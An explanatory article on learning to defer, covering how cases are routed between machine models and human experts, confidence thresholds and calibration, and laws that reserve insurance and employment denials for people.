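# Learning to defer: routing decisions between AI systems and human experts

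## What it means to route cases between a machine and an expert

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods for splitting decisions between a computer model and a human expert. When a case arrives, such as a scan, an insurance claim or an object detected by a sensor, a rule estimates which of the two is more likely to be right and sends the case to that one. Most examples in the literature come from medicine, lending and criminal justice. The name dates from 2017, but engineers have worked on parts of the problem since the 1950s.

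### The parts of the system

The model takes a case and returns an answer, usually with a confidence score, a number that shows the model's certainty in that answer. The expert is a person who can decide the same case. The router is the rule or second model that picks which of the two will decide (papers also call it the rejector, the deferral function or the triage policy). A deferred case goes to the expert, whose answer becomes the outcome. A machine-decided case is one the model settles without an expert looking at it. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model decides, so at 80% coverage the expert sees one case in five.

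*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced the term "learning to defer", assumed an expert with information that the model lacks, such as the result of a further test. That information is one reason to ask a person even when the model makes the best possible use of its own inputs. But the router has to predict whether the expert will do better using only the model's inputs, before the expert has looked at the case.

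Recent papers use the word "expert" more broadly. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the expert may be a human or another model. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) describes sending each input to the most reliable model in a pool as the most common way to deploy the method. The mathematics barely changes when the expert is a model, but much else does, because a model does not tire and nobody expects it to take responsibility for a decision.

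Routing also differs from advice. A judge who reads a computer's risk score before ruling on bail is taking advice, but still sees every defendant. Under routing, no person sees the cases the machine decides. Routing can still include advice on the deferred cases, if the expert sees the model's answer before deciding.

The word "triage" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. Hospital staff use it for ranking patients by urgency, where every patient eventually sees a doctor. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) uses it for a process in which an algorithm alone handles some cases and others receive human attention. Only the second is routing, because it determines whether a doctor looks at a case at all, not just when. Software that moves likely strokes to the top of a radiologist's list does no routing as long as the radiologist reads the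 whole list. If nobody ever reads the cases at the bottom, the ranking has become routing, even though nobody decided that it should.

### An example with fixed numbers

Suppose that, of 10,000 cases, 7,000 are ordinary, 2,000 are ambiguous because their evidence conflicts, and 1,000 are unusual because they differ from most of the machine's training data. The machine and the expert each have their own error rate on each kind of case.

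| Kind of case | Number | Machine's error rate | Machine's errors | Expert's error rate | Expert's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,000 | 1% | 70 | 3% | 210 |
| Ambiguous | 2,000 | 15% | 300 | 8% | 160 |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 10% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.7% | 570 | 4.7% | 470 |

A manager who had to give every case to one of them would pick the expert, who makes 470 errors against the machine's 570. But the better choice depends on the type of case. The expert makes three times as many mistakes as the machine on ordinary cases, which are most of the work, while the machine makes nearly twice as many as the expert on the other 3,000.

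Cases are not labeled by type, so the router has to infer whether each one is ordinary, ambiguous or unusual. The machine's confidence score helps only in part. It drops on ambiguous cases, but it is as high on unusual cases as on ordinary ones, although the machine is wrong twenty times as often on the unusual ones.

Raghu and colleagues ran into a problem related to the misleading confidence in this example. They could not treat their neural network's raw outputs as error probabilities because the outputs were poorly calibrated, so they had to build a correction. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In the example, the machine's confidence could look well calibrated across all 10,000 cases and still be misleading on the unusual thousand.

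### Three designs

The simplest design is a fixed confidence cutoff, say 0.9. The machine keeps every case that scores above it, and the expert gets the rest. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to two thresholds on a scale from confident no to confident yes, with the expert taking the cases between them. The design needs no retraining and no data about the expert. On eye scans, Raghu and colleagues found that sorting cases by the model's uncertainty alone beat using either the machine or the doctors alone. But the design provides no basis for choosing 0.9 over 0.8.

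In selective prediction, declining to answer is part of the goal from the start. The model should make as few errors as possible on the cases it keeps, given either a limit on how many it may decline or a fixed penalty for each one it declines. The solution may be a cutoff on the confidence score or a separate function trained together with the model, as in *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016). In that paper's examples, the penalty might represent an extra medical test or a phone call that an automated system passes to a customer representative. The penalty is the same for every declined case, however well the representative handles it.

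In learning to defer, the router compares the model's chance of being right on each case with the expert's. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), the ideal rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being right on the case exceeds the probability that the best possible model gives to its top answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) likewise says that learning to defer explicitly models the performance of the human fallback, which plain abstention leaves out.

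Madras and colleagues explain the practical difference with skin cancer. Under selective prediction, a model that has learned it does badly on melanomas without pigment passes them to the doctor. But if the doctor does even worse on them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. And where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should hand over cases that it would otherwise have kept. They prove that selective prediction, which they call rejection learning, is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's loss is the same on every case. That special case does not apply to the example of 10,000 cases, where the expert's error rate runs from 3% to 10%.

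A cutoff leaves the unusual cases with the machine because their scores match those of ordinary cases, and so does selective prediction when it uses only the score. In pattern recognition, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already identified the general problem that the standard rejection rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities behind it contain errors. It proposed separate thresholds for separate classes as a remedy. A learned router can also use the features of the case itself, so it may be able to pick out the unusual ones, but only if those features distinguish them and the training data contain enough such cases, with some record of how experts did on them.

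### Where the idea came from

The idea of a machine that abstains began with reading printed characters. At the Burroughs Corporation, Chow worked on recognising characters damaged by poor printing or electrical noise. His paper *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision and allowed the system to reject a character instead of naming it. One version of his goal was to minimise the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best possible rejection rule, which is to reject when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. It also showed that the error rate follows directly from how the rejection rate varies. Chow's theory assigns a loss to rejecting a character but does not consider who reads it afterwards or how well.

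Engineers who studied pilots, by contrast, cared a great deal about the person, mostly about how busy that person was. William Rouse (1975) compared fixed and shifting divisions of responsibility in *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976) described the pilot and the computer as two very different and imperfect servers working on one queue of tasks, and argued that who takes which task should depend on the situation.

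In *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, a paper for a 1978 NASA conference, Chu and Rouse tested computer help on eight engineering students at a simulated cockpit. The students flew a mapped route while watching six dials for faults in systems such as the engines and fuel. The computer began clearing faults when the number waiting, weighted by priority, passed a threshold. This threshold stayed at 3 in some runs, while in others it fell to 1 whenever the autopilot failed and the student had to fly by hand. Computer help shortened the waiting times, and the adjustable threshold shortened them further.

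This experiment routed tasks by workload. The computer took a fault because the pilot had no time for it, and the experiment assumed that the computer made no mistakes on the tasks it took. Learning to defer addresses whether the machine or the expert is more likely to be right, which isn't in question when the machine is error-free.

Madras and colleagues combined a model that can abstain with a model of the expert who decides the cases it passes on. They lacked records of real expert decisions, so they trained a second neural network to stand in for the expert and gave it a fact that the first network never saw. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who would reoffend, that fact was whether the person had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of the answer. The stand-in expert erred on 24% of cases, against 29% for the first network.

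In their most telling test, the researchers made the expert unreliable by flipping 30% of its answers on defendants below the average age, which pushed its overall accuracy below the model's. The learned router responded by deferring more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and the best combinations beat both the model alone and the expert alone. A router that used only the model's score could not adapt, because the score contained no information about where the expert was weak. The test is good evidence that the mechanism works when experts have a visible pattern of strengths, but much weaker evidence that real judges or doctors have one, since the researchers created the pattern themselves.

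Raghu and colleagues used real doctors' judgements of whether photographs of the back of the eye showed diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Several doctors had graded each test image independently, and a group had then discussed it and agreed on a grade, which served as the truth. Doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of images and the algorithm on about 4%, but the best split of the images between them brought the error down to about 3.5%. Comparing only the first two error rates, as is usual, would have led the hospital to automate every case.

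To find such a split, they trained two small networks, one to predict where doctors would go wrong and one to predict where the algorithm would. On most images the algorithm was at least as good as the doctors, but on around 5% the doctors were less likely to be wrong. Only some of the gain came from giving those images to doctors. The rest came from the time doctors saved on easy images, which they could use to give second and third opinions on the hard ones. No doctor worked under this arrangement, since the researchers used grades that doctors had already given. Doctors in a clinic that adopted it might read images differently when most of them are hard.

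Raghu and colleagues argued from these results that triage deserves the sustained effort that machine-learning researchers had spent on prediction, and that it might even offer a higher return. Work on routers has since become a field of its own. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (2026) returns to much the same situation as the pilots' problem, for which Chu and Rouse had a threshold. In the paper, experts have limited time and cases wait in a queue for them, so the downside of deferring one more case depends on how many are already waiting.

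### The question of control

In the system that Madras and colleagues describe, the expert passes on the model's answer whenever the model gives one. In the 1978 cockpit, by contrast, a flashing sign showed the pilot which fault the computer was about to take, and the pilot could take it first and could override any decision the computer had made. If the machine in the example keeps 7,000 cases and the expert decides 3,000, the expert fully determines those 3,000 outcomes but cannot object to a wrong answer among the 7,000, or know that one exists. Whether a person who sees only the cases a router selects still controls the outcome depends on what counts as control. It may belong to whoever sets the router's rule and can change it, or it may require the power to pull back any single case, as the pilot could. Writing about industrial plants, Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983)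 that automation which leaves the operator responsible for abnormal conditions may expand the operator's problems instead of removing them. An expert who receives only the cases the machine could not settle is in a similar position.

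## Deciding which decisions the machine may take at all

Before an organisation builds a router, it has to choose which outcomes the machine may produce without a person. It cannot base that choice on accuracy alone, because accuracy weights every error equally and does not depend on whether a right answer came from software or from someone who can explain it.

### Listing the outcomes and pricing the errors

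Suppose the 10,000 cases in the running example are requests to a health insurer to pay for treatment. The insurer can grant a valid request, refuse an invalid one, refuse a valid one (a false refusal) or grant an invalid one (a false grant). It can also approve less than the doctor asked for, or ask for more documents while the patient waits. Deferring a request to a human expert also makes the patient wait. If the rules for the machine leave out one of these outcomes, the machine can still cause it. For example, if the insurer forbids the machine to refuse requests but forgets about delays, the machine can hold a request until the patient gives up.

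The organisation then has to decide how heavily to weigh each error, which depends on whose loss it counts. *How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) shows this for hate speech on social media. Sending a post to a human moderator costs the company money and leaves a possibly hateful post up for users to see until the moderator gets to it.

A survey asked 160 people to rate a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Half of the participants could answer with a number of any size, so someone who found one decision three times as bad as another could give it a number three times as large. The researchers needed these ratios to work out how heavily to weigh each kind of decision. Participants appeared to mind more when the platform acted against a harmless post than when it missed a hateful one. But they were judging invented decisions about strangers'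 posts, and people whom the hateful posts attacked might rate the decisions differently.

How much worse one error is than the other determines how sure the machine must be before it acts. If a false refusal is ten times as bad as a false grant, a correct refusal counts as a gain of 1, because it avoids a false grant, and a false refusal counts as a loss of 10. If the machine is right with probability p, refusing has an expected gain of p − 10(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 10/11, about 91%. In the general form given by Lammerts and colleagues, the threshold is γ/(γ + 1) when a wrong decision is γ times as bad as a right one is good. The formula works only if the machine's confidence is calibrated, and it leaves out how well the expert would do on the same case.

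The figure of ten is invented, but insurers have a reason to weight false refusals heavily, because patients rarely contest them. InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* quotes the state senator Josh Becker, who cited data from the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy research group, showing that insurers across the United States denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. Many of those denials may have been correct, so the figures don't show how many mistakes went uncorrected, but they do show that an insurer can't rely on patients to find its mistakes. An insurer has a motive to look for false grants itself, because they cost it money.

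### The one-sided rule

Under a one-sided rule, the machine may grant a request or clear someone, but only a human may make a decision that refuses, penalises or harms them. If the machine proposes an unfavourable answer, the router sends the case to an expert, however confident the machine is. If the answer is favourable, the router can still compare the machine's likely accuracy with the expert's and defer some of those cases too.

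On the 7,000 ordinary cases, the machine makes 70 errors and the expert would make 210, so routing by accuracy leaves all 7,000 cases with the machine. Suppose 5,950 of these requests are valid and 1,050 are not, and the machine's 70 errors are 20 false refusals and 50 false grants. The machine then refuses 1,020 requests, 1,000 of them correctly.

The one-sided rule sends those 1,020 requests to the expert. If the expert's 3% error rate applies to both valid and invalid requests, the expert wrongly refuses about one of the 20 valid requests and wrongly grants 30 of the 1,000 invalid ones. The table assigns a loss of 1 to a false grant and 10 to a false refusal.

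| Who decides the 7,000 ordinary cases | False refusals | False grants | All errors | Cost of errors | Cases the expert reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine decides all | 20 | 50 | 70 | 250 | 0 |
| Machine grants, expert decides the rest | 1 | 80 | 81 | 90 | 1,020 |
| Expert decides all | 178 | 32 | 210 | 1,812 | 7,000 |

The one-sided rule makes more errors than the machine alone but costs little more than a third as much, so a router trained only to minimise the number of errors would never choose it. The result doesn't depend much on the ten-to-one cost ratio, because, leaving aside the expert's time, the rule is cheaper than the machine alone once a false refusal costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a false grant.

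The cost depends more on the expert. If the expert tends to go along with the machine and upholds ten of the 20 false refusals, the cost doubles to 180. If the expert approves every refusal without really reading it, the cost returns to 250, and the insurer has also paid for 1,020 readings.

Those readings are the rule's main drawback. The expert already has the 3,000 ambiguous and unusual cases, so 1,020 more raise the workload by a third, and every patient whose request the machine would have refused waits longer for an answer. The rule saves 160 units, so it is worthwhile only if each extra reading costs less than about 0.16 of a false grant, or roughly $160 if a false grant costs $1,000.

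Reserving a decision for the expert also differs here from pricing its errors. An insurer that only priced its errors would stop sending these refusals to the expert once a reading cost more than $160, while one with a one-sided rule would keep sending them.

The rule also protects patients when the machine's confidence is misleading, as it is on unusual cases. With a 91% confidence cutoff, the machine could wrongly refuse many unusual requests. Under the one-sided rule, an expert sees all of those refusals, but unusual requests that the machine wrongly grants still get through.

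All of this assumes that it is clear which outcome is harmful. In cancer screening, the favourable answer is the dangerous one, because a patient who is wrongly cleared goes home untreated. A hospital would have to reverse the rule and let the machine refer patients for more tests but never dismiss them. Bail is harder because detention harms the defendant and release may harm someone else. Letting the machine release people while only a judge may detain them protects defendants from the machine's mistakes but leaves everyone else exposed to them.

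### Laws that reserve decisions to people

California's SB 1120 comes closest to a plain one-sided rule. It took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, and covers how health plans and disability insurers judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), a plan's staff may approve a request, but only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny or modify one. This restriction applies to clerks as well as software, and the statute adds that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity.

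The statute seems to allow a machine to approve requests, although one sentence, read alone, would prevent this by reserving any "determination of medical necessity" to a licensed professional. That sentence refers back to the subdivision on denials and modifications. Another passage regulates the information on which a tool "bases its determination", which would make little sense if tools could not make any determinations.

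Under SB 1120, a health plan has at most five business days to decide after it receives the information it needs, and at most 72 hours when the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. If a router sends every denial to a clinician, the plan must employ enough clinicians to read them in that time. The plan must send the patient each denial in writing, with the clinical reasons, the criteria used and instructions for filing a grievance. The letter to the patient's doctor must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

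Arizona reached a similar result by a different route. An earlier House version of House Bill 2175 would have banned the use of AI to deny claims, but the text the governor signed, Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), never mentions AI. Since the start of July 2026, it has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". So the director cannot simply sign off on advice from a junior colleague or a program. But the word "solely" still allows the director to give a machine's recommendation a lot of weight, and because the law covers only denials, it doesn't stop a machine from delaying a request.

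The Arizona Medical Association, which introduced the bill, nonetheless presents it in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) as protection against AI. The new duty adds to existing ones. According to a bill summary from the Arizona House of Representatives, state law already required a written explanation signed by the medical director and several levels of review, up to an external, independent one.

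California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which applies a weaker form of the rule to employment, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on a system's output must have a person corroborate it. If the person cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on such a system and give contact details for a person who can answer questions. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

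This is much less than SB 1120 requires for insurance, because the machine can still supply the main reason for the dismissal. The person may also corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a delivery company's software marks a driver as slow because of faulty location records, a manager who checks the rating against those records will wrongly confirm it.

SB 947 is the narrower successor to a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill also covered hiring and promotion, and HR Dive reported his objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. Reserving too many decisions for humans can create this kind of unnecessary burden.

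The EU's AI Act mostly does not reserve decisions for humans. Its *Article 14* (European Commission), on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it (automation bias), override or reverse its output, and stop it. A lender could meet these requirements and still let the machine refuse applicants, provided that someone could step in. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, separately restricts solely automated decisions.

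Article 14 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although this requirement does not apply to police, migration, asylum and border authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Another provision of the act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), covers biometric searches carried out after the event. It forbids police to base a decision solely on the search result, but only if the decision has an adverse legal effect on a person.

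It is unclear how Article 14 of the EU AI Act would apply to a router. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation", and it is hard to see how they could do that when the machine decided a case they never saw. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that even defining effective oversight remains difficult.

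Regulators now have more time to work that out. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### The objection from accuracy

Reserving a decision for a human expert can make it less accurate. If a law gave all 7,000 ordinary cases to the expert, errors would triple and their cost would rise from 250 to 1,812. Nearly all of that cost would come from the expert refusing valid requests, which would harm the patients the law was meant to protect.

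The reply is that an error rate measures only how often decisions are right. A patient whose insurer refuses a request also needs a reason that a doctor can dispute, a way to get the refusal reversed and a person who has to answer for it. An insurer could give reasons for a machine's refusal and hear appeals against it, so of the three, accountability depends most on a person having made the decision. Becker's figures also suggest that appeals are rare, so most patients depend on someone having taken care over the original refusal.

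This reply is weak when the answer is yes, because a patient who gets the treatment has no refusal to dispute. It is therefore better to reserve only the refusals for humans and leave approvals to whichever decider is more accurate. On the ordinary cases, this adds 11 errors to the machine's 70, whereas reserving every case adds 140.

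## Setting a confidence threshold

After an organisation decides which outcomes the machine may produce, it must decide how confident the machine has to be to produce one. The classic method is the rejection rule from Chow's 1970 paper, which sets the confidence cutoff based on the cost of a human review.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and deferring a case to a person has a loss of c. Let m be the probability that the machine's top answer is correct. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − m, so deferring has the lower expected loss when m is below 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the machine should answer only when m is at least 0.9.

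The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general form of the rule, in which the machine picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds the loss assigned to abstaining. The loss assigned to abstaining can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), because some cases need a specialist and others a clerk.

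The rule only requires the probability estimate to fall on the correct side of the cutoff. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8. Whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 does not affect the decision.

Chow's c does not account for the expert's mistakes. If the expert errs with probability r, the expected loss from a review is c + r, and the machine should abstain only when m is below 1 − c − r. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the same condition in money. If misreading an invoice costs $50, a review costs $2 and 3% of reviewed invoices are still wrong afterwards, the cutoff is 1 − 2/50 − 0.03, or 0.93. With perfect reviewers it would be 0.96.

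In the running example, suppose each reading by the expert counts as 0.02 of an error. The expert's error rate is 3% on ordinary cases, 8% on ambiguous ones and 10% on unusual ones, so the confidence cutoffs are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88. The machine is right on 99%, 85% and 80% of these cases, respectively, so it should keep the ordinary cases and defer the rest. No single cutoff is correct for all three types, so learning to defer estimates the expert's accuracy case by case.

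### One cutoff and 10,000 cases

The machine's scores are lower on the ambiguous cases than on the others, so a cutoff can separate them. The 2,000 ambiguous cases go to the expert, who gets 160 wrong. The machine keeps the other 8,000 and makes 70 errors on the ordinary cases and 200 on the unusual ones. The total is 430 errors, fewer than the 470 the expert would make alone or the 570 the machine would. But nearly half of the 430 are on unusual cases that the machine scored as highly as ordinary ones.

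Raising the cutoff doesn't single out the unusual cases, because they get the same scores as the ordinary ones. Every additional 800 cases sent to the expert include about 700 ordinary and 100 unusual ones. The expert makes 31 errors on those 800, while the machine would have made 27.

A risk-coverage curve shows this kind of trade-off by plotting coverage against selective risk, the error rate on the cases that the machine keeps. The first two columns of the table below give points on the curve for the running example, assuming that the scores do not rank cases within the high-scoring and low-scoring groups.

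| Coverage | Selective risk | Machine's errors | Expert's errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.7% | 570 | 0 | 570 |
| 93% | 5.0% | 465 | 56 | 521 |
| 80% | 3.4% | 270 | 160 | 430 |
| 40% | 3.4% | 135 | 315 | 450 |
| 0% | none | 0 | 470 | 470 |

Below 80% coverage the curve is flat, because the score contains no more information about where the errors are. For other models, the curve can rise as coverage falls. Lonkar notes that raising the cutoff is not mathematically guaranteed to lower selective risk.

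An organisation can use the curve to choose a cutoff without putting a price on each review. It can set a maximum error rate and keep as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) prefer the first approach because the downside of deferring is sometimes hard to quantify, as when an autopilot hands control back to the driver. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches, like Chow's, lead to a cutoff on expected loss, with a random choice for cases that fall exactly on it.

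However, selective risk does not count the expert's errors. An organisation that limited the machine's error rate to 5% would have the machine decide 93% of cases and end up with 521 errors in total, 91 more than at 80% coverage. No cutoff would meet a 3% limit.

### Two thresholds

For a yes-or-no question, Chow's rule sets a lower threshold of c and an upper threshold of 1 − c on the probability of yes.

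When the two errors have unequal costs, each cutoff has to be set separately. In the health insurer example, a false refusal costs 10, a false grant costs 1 and a review by a reliable expert costs 0.05. If p is the probability that a request is valid, granting it has an expected cost of 1 − p and refusing it has an expected cost of 10p. The machine should decide only when one of these is below the 0.05 cost of review, so it should grant when p is above 0.95 and refuse when p is below 0.005. The option of review raises the certainty needed for a refusal from 91% to 99.5%. The one-sided rule removes the lower cutoff, so the machine never refuses.

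Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers and no agreed price for a review. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, look for the best pair of cutoffs within such a budget. If p is the machine's probability that a case is positive, the gain from reviewing the case is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the chance that the machine would have been wrong. To get the most answers right, reviewers should take the cases nearest 0.5. If the goal is a high F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives found, reviewers should take cases lower on the scale, because the best cutoff for F1 is half of the best achievable F1 and so is never above 0.5.

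Muric and Minton tested the scheme only on simulated scores, assuming perfect calibration and reviewers who never make mistakes. Their advice to review the cases nearest 0.5 is weaker if experts also find those cases hard.

An organisation that distrusts its model's probabilities can set both cutoffs from observed errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) does this with a ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases a model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, at every cutoff. The method picks the two points on the curve with the lowest total cost. In theory this gives the same result as Chow's rule, but the paper cites tests on real data in which the ROC method did better. It also argues that nobody ever has the exact probabilities Chow's rule needs.

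### Measuring and repairing calibration

Chow's m is a true probability, but a neural network's output, though also a number between 0 and 1, may not behave like one. To check, researchers sort labelled cases into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots these pairs. The expected calibration error is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

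The expected calibration error depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and it can hide large gaps between confidence and accuracy within a bin, so Lonkar recommends reporting it by type of case and alongside the Brier score. In the running example, suppose the machine gives a confidence of 0.966 to each of the 8,000 ordinary and unusual cases and 0.85 to each ambiguous one. It gets 7,730 of the 8,000 right (96.6%) and 85% of the ambiguous ones, so its calibration error is practically zero, even though it is right on 99% of the ordinary cases and 80% of the unusual ones. If it gave the 8,000 cases a confidence of 0.99 instead, its calibration error would still be only about 2 percentage points, but its confidence on the unusual cases would be 19 points too high.

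Repairing calibration means fitting a function that maps raw scores to observed accuracy, using labelled cases that the model did not train on. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities all more extreme or all less extreme. Sigmoid scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more data.

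For a yes-or-no question, none of these methods reorders the cases, though isotonic regression can create ties. Recalibration therefore leaves the risk-coverage curve roughly unchanged and changes only which point on it a cutoff of 0.9 selects. It also cannot distinguish an ordinary case from an unusual one with the same score.

Without calibration, a cutoff of 0.9 only marks a position in a ranking of cases by confidence. The model's answers above the cutoff might be 99% right or 70% right, and an organisation can't tell which until it checks them. The same is true of a confidence cutoff in a weapon's target-recognition software, where checking is much harder.

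The unusual cases need a different kind of test. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection, which correspond to the ambiguous and the unusual cases in the example. A score that divides 100% among the known answers can show a conflict between them, but it can't show that none of them fits. A novelty check measures how far the case lies from the training examples.

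### Guarantees and their assumptions

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a cutoff with a statistical guarantee, even if the score is badly calibrated. Their method starts with a trained model, a sample of labelled cases, a maximum error rate, and an acceptable chance of exceeding that rate. It sorts the sample by confidence and searches for the lowest acceptable cutoff, halving the search range each time. For each cutoff it tries, it counts the errors among the cases above that cutoff and calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the count. The cutoff is acceptable if this rate is within the maximum. Because any of the cutoffs might look good by luck, the method divides the acceptable chance of failure among them.

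"Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks" (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) tests a method for choosing a confidence cutoff. The first test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and a network that was right 93.5% of the time. The method used about 5,000 images to choose a cutoff that would keep the error rate to at most 1%, with a 0.1% chance of failure. On about 5,000 other images, the network answered 78.6% and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the method guaranteed a 2% error rate while answering almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five.

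The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but the machine will then handle fewer cases or have an error bound far from the target. The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be independent draws from the same population as future cases.

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of answers, with a guarantee that the sets will contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The user takes, for example, 999 labelled cases and scores how poorly the model predicted each true answer, perhaps as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. The 900th smallest score becomes the limit. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the limit. If the set contains exactly one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, the expert does.

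This works for any model, provided that the new case and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. But the 90% applies to all cases together, not to the ones the machine decides. For a yes-or-no question, a set that contains both answers can't be wrong, so all the misses fall on the other cases. If 80% of cases get a single answer and 10% of all cases are misses, as many as one in eight of the machine's decisions could be wrong.

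Both guarantees are averages, and neither holds once the mix of cases changes. If the unusual cases in the example doubled to 2,000 and the ordinary ones fell to 6,000, the machine would still handle 8,000 cases at the same cutoff. Its errors would rise from 270 to 460, an error rate of 5.75%, while the scores would look the same as before.

### Steel defects and the 0.90 cutoff

*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a system that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. It sends an image to a person when the network's confidence is below 0.90 or when the confidence scores of its top two answers differ by less than 0.10. The researchers fixed both thresholds before the final test on 270 images.

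| Confidence | Images | Right answers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 12 | Person |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 223 | Person |
| 0.90 or above | 33 | 33 | Machine |

The rule sent 237 images to people to catch both of the network's errors. Even if the inspectors never erred, this would be worthwhile only if missing an error were worse than doing about 118 reviews. The network was also underconfident, since it got every image in the middle row right with an average confidence of 80%. The rule about the top two answers made no difference, because all four images it applied to already had a confidence below 0.90.

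A cutoff of 0.60 would have sent only 14 images to people and still caught both errors, but adopting it on that evidence would be a mistake. On any test set, someone who has seen the errors can place the cutoff just above the highest-scoring one and report that the machine made no errors on the cases it kept. That result would come from the choice of cutoff and would not show how the system performs on new images. Two errors are also too few to show where errors usually fall, and the next one could easily score 0.75. Lonkar's framework therefore sets the cutoff on one sample, evaluates it once on another, and forbids relaxing it after anyone has seen the test errors.

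The researchers used a separate set of validation images to choose between versions of the network. The chosen version got all of these right, so they could not have used the set to find a better cutoff. They would need new labelled images, preferably from a working production line. If 256 new images scored above 0.60 and the network got them all right, the researchers could be 95% confident that its true error rate on such images was below about 1.2%.

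The machine decided 33 images itself, too few to support a strong claim about its accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on them runs from 89.4% to 100%. By Lonkar's formula, it takes 299 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1%, and about 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

A sample of clean images would not cover a dirty lens either. When the researchers added mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 87.8%, and at stronger settings it fell below 40%. The dataset also has no pictures of undamaged steel, so the network assigns a defect to every image. A flawless sheet would be a novel case, but the softmax score can't show that.

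### Language models

A language model's confidence score could be the probability it gave its chosen answer, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, or the number it gives when asked how sure it is. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found these self-reported numbers poorly calibrated and sensitive to the wording of the question.

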